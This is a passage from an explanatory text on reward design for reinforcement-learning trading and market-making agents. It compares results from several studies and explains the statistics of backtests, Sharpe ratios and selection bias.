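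They trained agents to trade the stocks of the NASDAQ 100 index with several algorithms, including DDPG, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, an improved version of DDPG. They tuned the settings on data up to January 2025 and kept 2025 for the final evaluation. These are total returns for tuned agents in two environments. The first uses the differential Sharpe ratio with a drawdown penalty, and the second uses log return:

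| Environment and algorithm | Flat cost | Realistic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Stock trading, TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Portfolio weights, PPO | 31% | 28% |
| Portfolio weights, SAC | 30% | 29% |
| Portfolio weights, DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| Portfolio weights, TD3 | 26% | 32% |

Replacing the flat cost with the realistic one moved TD3 from worst to best among the algorithms at choosing portfolio weights. Abbade and Costa do not say how many seeds they used, so a difference of one or two points means little, and even larger differences could be partly due to chance.

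Trading behaviour changed more clearly. With default settings, TD3 traded 19 percent of its stock portfolio per day under the flat cost and 1 percent under the realistic one. Its daily costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000, while its total return fell only from 22 to 18 percent. Tuning the settings also reduced trading, and it cut SAC's trading costs by 82 percent.

Each backtest used one cost model, so the returns reflect both a change in strategy and a change in the cost of each trade. Testing the flat-cost agents under realistic costs would separate the two effects and show how much of the agents' apparent profit would remain in a real market.

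### Market making and speculative profit

A market maker continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. If it buys 100 shares at 99.50 and sells them at 101.00, it earns 150. When only one of its orders goes through, it is left with an inventory that gains or loses value as the price moves. Its profit at each step is therefore

spread income + inventory × price change.

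An agent trained on this total may learn to speculate on price moves instead of earning the spread. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner, Savani and colleagues, 2018) tests two ways to discourage this. Symmetric damping removes a share η of both gains and losses on the inventory, while asymmetric damping removes that share only from gains. Here η is a damping factor, not the window setting of the Sharpe ratio. With η at 0.6, a gain of 100 counts as 40 under either method, but a loss of 100 counts as −40 under symmetric damping and −100 under asymmetric damping.

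If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, holding the inventory has an expected reward of zero under symmetric damping and −30 under asymmetric damping. Asymmetric damping works like an inventory penalty that grows with the size of price moves. Symmetric damping only makes speculation less rewarding, so an agent that expects a trend still has a reason to hold a large inventory.

Spooner and colleagues trained agents on order data for ten stocks from 2010 and tested them on later days. They used SARSA, a table-like relative of Q-learning, and not a deep network. These are the average daily profits for three stocks, with the standard deviation across days. Profits are in units of 10,000 times the average spread:

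| Stock | Plain profit | Symmetric damping | Asymmetric damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.5 ± 155.3 | −11.8 ± 214.2 | 13.9 ± 10.6 |
| Vodafone | 6.7 ± 37.3 | 8.9 ± 93.1 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |
| GSK | 13.5 ± 29.9 | 30.0 ± 135.9 | 9.6 ± 10.7 |

Asymmetric damping made profits less variable for all ten stocks but raised average profit for only five. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a direct inventory penalty also made profits less variable but lowered their average.

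For HSBC, the agents switched from large, one-sided inventories to small, balanced ones as η rose from about 0.05 to 0.1. The right value of η varied between stocks. Damping also made training more stable. Gains and losses on a large inventory can far exceed the spread income, which makes it hard to learn the value of good quotes. Researchers still use this reward, for example in the baseline of *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026).

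Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such rewards using DQN in a simulated market, in work that first appeared in 2023. The thesis proposes a penalty that grows as the inventory approaches a limit based on the agent's cash. At the limit, the penalty equals a weight times the size of the reward itself. A gain of 100 then counts as 80 with a weight of 0.2, as 0 with a weight of 1 and as −400 with a weight of 5. These are the returns after 150 test sessions of two simulated hours each:

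| Reward | Return |
|---|---|
| Spread income minus hedging costs | −0.5% |
| The same, minus a fixed penalty per unit of inventory | 1.0% |
| Full profit with asymmetric damping (η = 0.1) | 17.3% |
| Full profit, no penalty | 24.5% |
| Full profit, penalty weight 0.2 | 28.1% |
| Full profit, penalty weight 0.5 | 15.3% |
| Full profit, penalty weight 1 | 1.7% |
| Full profit, penalty weight 5 | −0.2% |

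Agents with a small penalty did slightly better than agents with none, but most of the profit disappeared as the weight rose from 0.2 to 1. At higher weights, the agents quoted less attractive prices, traded less and paid more often to reduce their inventory.

Fernández Vicente concludes from the poor result in the first row that a reward should include some penalty on inventory. But the reward in that row also leaves out changes in the inventory's value, so the agent could build up a large position without losses on it reducing the reward. An agent rewarded for full profit, with no inventory penalty, returned 24.5 percent, which suggests that the poor result came mostly from leaving out those changes.

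Including such price changes in the reward doesn't have to alter the optimal policy. If the reward counts all the cash the agent pays and receives, and values the remaining inventory at the end, then revaluing the inventory at every step is a form of potential-based shaping, as *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* points out. The agent learns about price moves immediately instead of at the end of the episode. If the reward counts only spread income, it doesn't include the full cash flows, so leaving out the revaluation changes the task.

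The thesis's comparison also favours its own reward, because Fernández Vicente tried ten weights for the new penalty but only one setting for each competing reward. For asymmetric damping, that setting was 0.1, while Spooner and colleagues had used 0.6 in their main comparison.

Without a penalty, an agent may also stop trading. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), an agent trained without a penalty for high inventory and low cash repeatedly earned a reward of exactly zero, perhaps because it had learned that most trades lost money. The agent trained with the penalty had shorter early episodes but later traded for longer and earned more. The researchers suggest that the penalty taught it to keep enough cash for later trades and to avoid stock that would be hard to sell.

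## Trading: why a correct reward can still fail with limited data

When a trading agent does badly, its designer usually can't tell whether the reward was wrong, the algorithm failed to learn or the market offered no profit. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, removed most of this uncertainty by training PPO in a trading game whose best strategy mathematicians had already derived. Although the reward was correct, the agent fell far short of that strategy.

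### A game with a known solution

The agent plays a broker. One of its clients is an informed trader with private information about where the price is heading, and the others buy and sell at random. Every client order changes the broker's inventory. The broker can offset this by trading in the open market, but trading fast is expensive and trading slowly leaves it exposed to price changes. At the end of a session, it incurs a penalty equal to the square of its remaining inventory.

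A session has 5,000 steps, and at each one the agent chooses a trading speed between −100 and 100. The best speed is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's inventory and the current flow of random orders, and the weights depend on the time left.

The reward for each step is the change in the combined value of the broker's cash and inventory, minus the change in the penalty. These rewards add up to the final payoff. Wong and Campajola left out the effect of unpredictable price moves on the inventory's value, because it averages zero whatever the broker does. This reduces noise without changing the expected total.

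They trained agents with five seeds per setting and four million steps per seed. Some agents used an ordinary feedforward network and others an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. These are the average payoffs on 250 new sessions with random client orders:

| Strategy | Broker sees everything | Informed trader's holdings and signal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Known strategy, with estimates of anything hidden | 0.13 | 0.13 |
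| PPO, feedforward network | −7.06 | −21.68 |
| PPO, LSTM | −39.19 | −24.11 |

If a broker never traded, the random orders would leave it with an inventory whose square averages about 40, so its payoff would be about −40. The feedforward agents that saw everything had therefore learned much of the hedging, though not well enough to break even. The LSTM agents with the same information had learned almost nothing. They did worse than LSTM agents with less information, which suggests that the training was unreliable.

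Without the random orders, the feedforward agents came within about 0.05 of the best payoff. But those agents also explored much more widely, with initial speeds that varied by about 20 instead of 1, so the random orders may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Where the learning broke down

A network that is too small to represent the best strategy can't learn it from any reward. To rule this out, Wong and Campajola trained the same networks by supervised learning, with the best speed as the correct answer for each state. The feedforward network's typical error was about 2, compared with 20 for the PPO agents. This test left out random client orders, but they add only one more term to the weighted sum, so the network could probably have represented the best strategy with them too.

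They then changed the feedforward agent's training in four ways:

| Change | Average effect on payoff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by 100 | −29.2 | −33.9 to −24.5 |
| Remove a small correction term from the reward | +1.5 | −7.3 to 10.3 |
| Remove the price from the agent's inputs | −1.1 | −8.6 to 6.4 |
| Add shaping based on the exact optimal values | +1.6 | −5.0 to 8.1 |

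Multiplying the rewards by 100 can't change the best strategy, but it lowered the payoff for every seed. The average in this set of runs fell from −5.75 to −34.99, which is little better than never trading. The critic also got worse, explaining only 42 percent of the variation in returns, compared with 93 percent with the original rewards. This fits the earlier finding that a new critic needs many updates to reach large values.

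The correction term accounts for the game moving in steps instead of continuously. Removing it had no detectable effect, but the interval is so wide that removal could have closed the whole gap to the best strategy or more than doubled it. Five seeds were enough to detect a very large drop in performance, but too few to detect a moderate difference.

The shaping result is the most surprising. It used the optimal value function, the ideal potential described earlier, so the expected reward for a step depended only on how far the agent's speed was from the best one:

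expected shaped reward = −w × (chosen speed − best speed)².

Yet shaping helped in only three of the five pairs of runs.

One reason may be that the signal is small. With the game's parameters, w is about 0.00000024, so an error of 20 on a single step lowers the reward by about 0.0001. The shaped reward also includes random changes in the optimal value from one step to the next, and its standard deviation was about 75 percent higher than that of the original reward. PPO's settings may have made this worse, because each action was evaluated by outcomes over roughly the next 100 steps, which mixes its effect with the noise and errors of many later actions.

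Wong and Campajola tested the critic in 120 states, comparing a speed 10 above the agent's choice with one 10 below it. They simulated the rest of the session 32 times after each action, using the same random events for both. The critic and the simulations agreed on the better action in 51.7 percent of the states, and in 49.3 percent of the 71 states where the simulations gave a clear answer. The critic could distinguish good states from bad ones, but it ranked nearby actions no better than chance.

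This makes the critic a plausible cause of the poor results, but doesn't prove it was the main one. Shaping with the optimal values gives the agent much of what a better critic would provide, and it didn't reliably help. A direct test would replace the critic's predictions with accurate ones during training.

Nobody tested longer training either. Four million steps are only 800 sessions, so PPO may have needed more. But more steps might not have helped, because performance sometimes declined late in training. Wong and Campajola accounted for this decline by keeping the version of each agent that did best on separate validation sessions.

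### How long a track record has to be

Eight hundred sessions are quick to simulate, but 800 trading days take more than three years. Replaying old prices doesn't produce new evidence about whether a strategy works.

Suppose a strategy earns an average of 5 basis points (0.05 percent) a day, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Over T days, the average return has a standard error of 1/√T percent. For the edge to be two standard errors above zero, T must satisfy

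0.05 = 2 × 1/√T, so T = (2/0.05)² = 1,600 days,

or a little over six years. This is a good strategy, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8. Recording returns every hour instead of every day wouldn't shorten the wait, because the average return per hour shrinks faster than its standard deviation.

Comparing two strategies, such as those learned from two rewards, usually takes longer. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derives the error in a Sharpe ratio estimated from past returns. When returns are independent, an annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T. If the returns of two strategies have a correlation of ρ, part of the error cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is

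√(1/T + 1/T − 2ρ/T) = √(2(1 − ρ)/T).

With ρ at 0.5, this is 1/√T. For a difference of 0.3 to reach two standard errors, T must be (2/0.3)², or about 44 years. With ρ at 0.9, the required T falls to about 9 years, so two rewards that lead to similar strategies are easier to compare.

Both calculations are optimistic. A strategy with exactly the assumed edge would pass a test at two standard errors only half the time. Passing 80 percent of the time would take about twice as long, roughly 12 and 87 years. The calculations also assume that the average returns, their volatility and their correlation never change, which is unlikely over decades.

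Real returns are rarely independent and normally distributed. Ledoit and Wolf (2008) show in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* that the usual test for comparing two Sharpe ratios is invalid when extreme returns are common or volatile days cluster together. They recommend a bootstrap that estimates the error by repeatedly resampling blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the clustering.

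Lo also warns against multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to get an annual one. If returns in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation shrinks geometrically as months get further apart, good months tend to follow good ones. Annual returns then vary more than the rule assumes, so it overstates the annual ratio by about 20 percent. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) identifies five recurring mistakes of this kind, starting with reporting a Sharpe ratio without its statistical significance.

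### Picking the best of many backtests

A designer who tries many rewards on the same price history and keeps the best result needs even more data. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by asking how good the best strategy would look if none had any skill. As *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out, the expected best Sharpe ratio among N independent strategies without skill is about

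S₀ = e_S × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))].

Here e_S is the standard error of one Sharpe ratio, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. In annual terms, the formula gives:

| Strategies tried | Three months of data | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

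If a designer tests ten useless rewards on one year of prices, the best Sharpe ratio will therefore be about 1.6. Seeds, algorithm settings and saved versions of an agent also count as trials if the designer uses backtests to choose among them. Testing ten rewards with five settings each and two seeds per setting makes 100 trials.

Many of these trials lead to similar strategies, so they are not independent. If every pair of estimated Sharpe ratios has a correlation of 0.75, for instance, the advantage gained by picking the best is half what it would be with independent trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore counts the effective number of independent trials. It also gives a rule for the length of history needed, about 2 ln(N)/S² years, where N is the number of independent trials and S is a Sharpe ratio that luck alone is not expected to reach. For 100 independent trials and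 an S of 1, this is about nine years.

The deflated Sharpe ratio turns the comparison with S₀ into a probability:

DSR = Φ((S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²)).

S is now the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio over T days, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. Skewness describes how lopsided the returns are (0 for a normal distribution), and kurtosis describes how common extreme returns are (3 for a normal distribution).

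Suppose a strategy has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1, or about 1.6 annualized, over 504 days. If it was the only strategy tried, S₀ is zero and the DSR is 99 percent, which is strong evidence of skill. If it was the best of 100, S₀ is 0.113 and the DSR falls to 38 percent, so the same returns are no evidence of skill.

Few researchers record how many trials they ran, but *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had recorded 545 by the time of its main test, which covered 139 days. This put S₀ for one of its strategies at 0.26 daily, or about 4 annualized, far above what any of them achieved.

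In Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, the effect of choosing by past performance is visible on later data, though the choice was between algorithm settings instead of rewards. They trained agents to bet on or against Bitcoin and Tesla shares, or to stay out of the market. For each of four algorithms and each asset, they tried 180 settings and picked one by its results in 2023 and 2024. They then entered a version of DQN in a live competition because it had the highest Sharpe ratio in that validation period. These are its results in a backtest on later data:

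| Strategy | Validation Sharpe ratio | Test Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, DQN | 2.11 | −0.55 |
| Bitcoin, buy and hold | 1.95 | −0.87 |
| Tesla, DQN | 3.29 | 1.38 |
| Tesla, buy and hold | 1.24 | 0.61 |

By the formula above, the best of 180 independent strategies with no skill would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 over the Bitcoin validation period and 2.4 over Tesla's. The Bitcoin result was barely above that level, while the Tesla result was well above it. The Tesla agent then beat buy and hold in a test of about one year, but that is too short to rule out luck.

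Besides selection, a change in the market could also explain the fall in the Bitcoin results. Bitcoin rose by 289 percent in the validation period and fell by 34 percent in the test period, so a strategy suited to a rising market would have done worse even if the designers had tested no alternatives. Another algorithm, DDPG, did better than the chosen one on both assets in the test, but Neagu and colleagues kept their original choice because switching after seeing the test results would have introduced a new selection bias.

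### Rewards chosen separately for each period

*GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check how well a reward chosen on past prices works later. In this system, a language model writes extra inputs for a PPO trading agent and extra reward terms, such as penalties for drawdown or frequent trading. By default, the system tries three designs in each of five rounds and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio in training. A new agent then trains with this design on the first half of a six-month window and trades in the second half. The researchers repeated this for six windows between December 2020 and December 2023.

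The table shows the results for a portfolio of Tesla, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson shares. It also gives the Sharpe ratio that led the system to choose each design:

| Window | Sharpe ratio when chosen | Test, chosen design | Test, plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Late 2021 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
| Early 2022 | 1.39 | −1.25 | −2.05 |
| Late 2022 | 0.79 | −0.72 | −2.30 |
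| Early 2023 | −0.55 | 2.71 | 1.99 |
| Late 2023 | −0.59 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

The Sharpe ratio in training did not predict the test result. The design with the second-lowest training ratio did best in the test, and one of the designs with the highest training ratios lost the most. The test results of the two kinds of agent rose and fell together, so most of the variation came from the market.

The system also chose between designs with very similar scores. For early 2022, the best designs from the first three rounds had Sharpe ratios of 1.31, 1.36 and 1.39. The available prices go back to 2000, but even with 22 years of data and a correlation of 0.9 between two strategies, the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.1. The winner was statistically indistinguishable from the other two, and its drawdown of 45.5 percent was the largest of the three.

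Still, the chosen designs had a higher Sharpe ratio than plain PPO in 35 of 36 comparisons across six portfolios and six windows, which is more often than luck would suggest. The system fixed each design before the test, so trying 15 designs per window can't have directly inflated these results. However, the 36 comparisons are not independent, because all six portfolios went through the same market periods.

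Repeating the experiment with three other seeds gave weaker results. In the main table, the chosen designs did better on 29 of 30 measures for the portfolio above, but with the new seeds they did better on 65 of 90. Wu and colleagues label the table of new results as a technology portfolio, but its figures closely resemble those of the mixed portfolio. Averaged over seeds, the chosen designs earned 3.2 percentage points more per window. If we treat the six windows as independent, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.7 to 7.1 points. The gain in Sharpe ratio was 0.27, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. This is some evidence of a benefit, but six short windows can't establish its size.

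More seeds would not narrow these intervals much, because the agents' returns in the repeated experiment typically varied by about 4 percentage points between seeds and by 16 between windows.

Wu and colleagues also tested a fixed reward with risk penalties. It beat plain PPO on all five measures in three windows and on none in early 2023. The figures look unreliable, so they are weak evidence that the reward's merits depend on the period. In early 2022, this agent and two others with fixed designs gained 13 to 16 percent, while all the other agents lost at least 17 percent. In early 2023, the pattern reversed. All the agents could hold only the same five stocks and cash, so gaps this large suggest that the results may not cover the same dates.

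### Less noisy rewards and simulated markets

One response to scarce data is to make the reward less noisy. Neagu and colleagues subtract the asset's log return from the agent's log return. They assume that the agent's trades don't affect the price, so the subtracted amount is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policy is best. While the agent holds the asset, its reward is zero instead of following the market's moves.

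When the agent stays out, however, its reward is minus the market's return. When it bets on a fall, the reward is roughly minus twice that return, which has four times the variance of the plain log return. Let p be 1 when the agent holds the asset, 0 when it stays out and −1 when it bets on a fall. The plain reward's variance is proportional to the average of p², and the new reward's to the average of (p − 1)², so the new reward is less noisy only if the average of p is above ½. For an untrained agent that chooses each position equally often, the new reward has 2.5 times the variance of the plain one. Neagu and colleagues did not train agents on the plain log return for comparison, so it is unclear whether the change helped.

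A simulator can provide as many sessions as the designer can run, but extra data helps only if the algorithm can use it to make better decisions. The broker game was itself a simulator, with a correct reward and no hidden errors, and PPO still did badly after four million steps.

A simulator can also be wrong about the market, and the harm can depend on the direction of the error. Wong and Campajola changed the broker's trading cost but kept the strategy calculated for the original cost. When the true cost was half the assumed one, this strategy earned 0.296 instead of the best possible 0.530. When the true cost was 50 percent higher than assumed, it fell only 0.004 short of the best possible.

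In *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, Halperin and Itkin (2026) argue that deep reinforcement learning often needs more data than finance can provide. They build into the network's training the equation that an optimal strategy must satisfy, so the network doesn't have to learn this structure from examples. Their method improved the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of 14 exchange-traded funds. However, they gave the method an artificial signal of known quality about future returns, so the result shows that it can use such a signal efficiently, but not that it can find one in real prices.

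### Starting from a known strategy

Instead of learning from nothing, an agent can start from a strategy that is already good. Wong and Campajola kept the broker's known strategy fixed and trained PPO to add a correction to its trading speed. The correction started at zero, so the agent began with the known strategy. They trained five agents for each of three true costs:

| True cost | Best possible payoff | Known strategy, unchanged | With PPO's correction |
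|---|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed cost | 0.5301 | 0.2963 | 0.3015 |
| As assumed | 0.0688 | 0.0688 | 0.0690 |
| 1.5 times the assumed cost | −0.1578 | −0.1616 | −0.1615 |

When the cost was halved, the correction raised the payoff for all five seeds, but the average gain of 0.0052 closed only 2.22 percent of the gap to the best strategy. The correction produced no reliable gain at the other two costs.

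Nearly all of the agent's performance therefore came from the strategy it started with. Starting there prevented the large losses PPO had made when learning from scratch, but the agent adapted very little. Its largest correction on the test sessions at half the cost was 1.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. Wider exploration didn't solve this and lowered the payoff of all five agents, probably because it moved them away from a good strategy before they had learned a better one.

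In this game, a broker could adapt more easily by measuring the new cost from its own trades and recalculating the strategy. Only one number had changed, so measuring it accurately would close the whole gap. A learned correction would be more useful when the market changes in a way the formula can't represent, but Wong and Campajola did not test that case.
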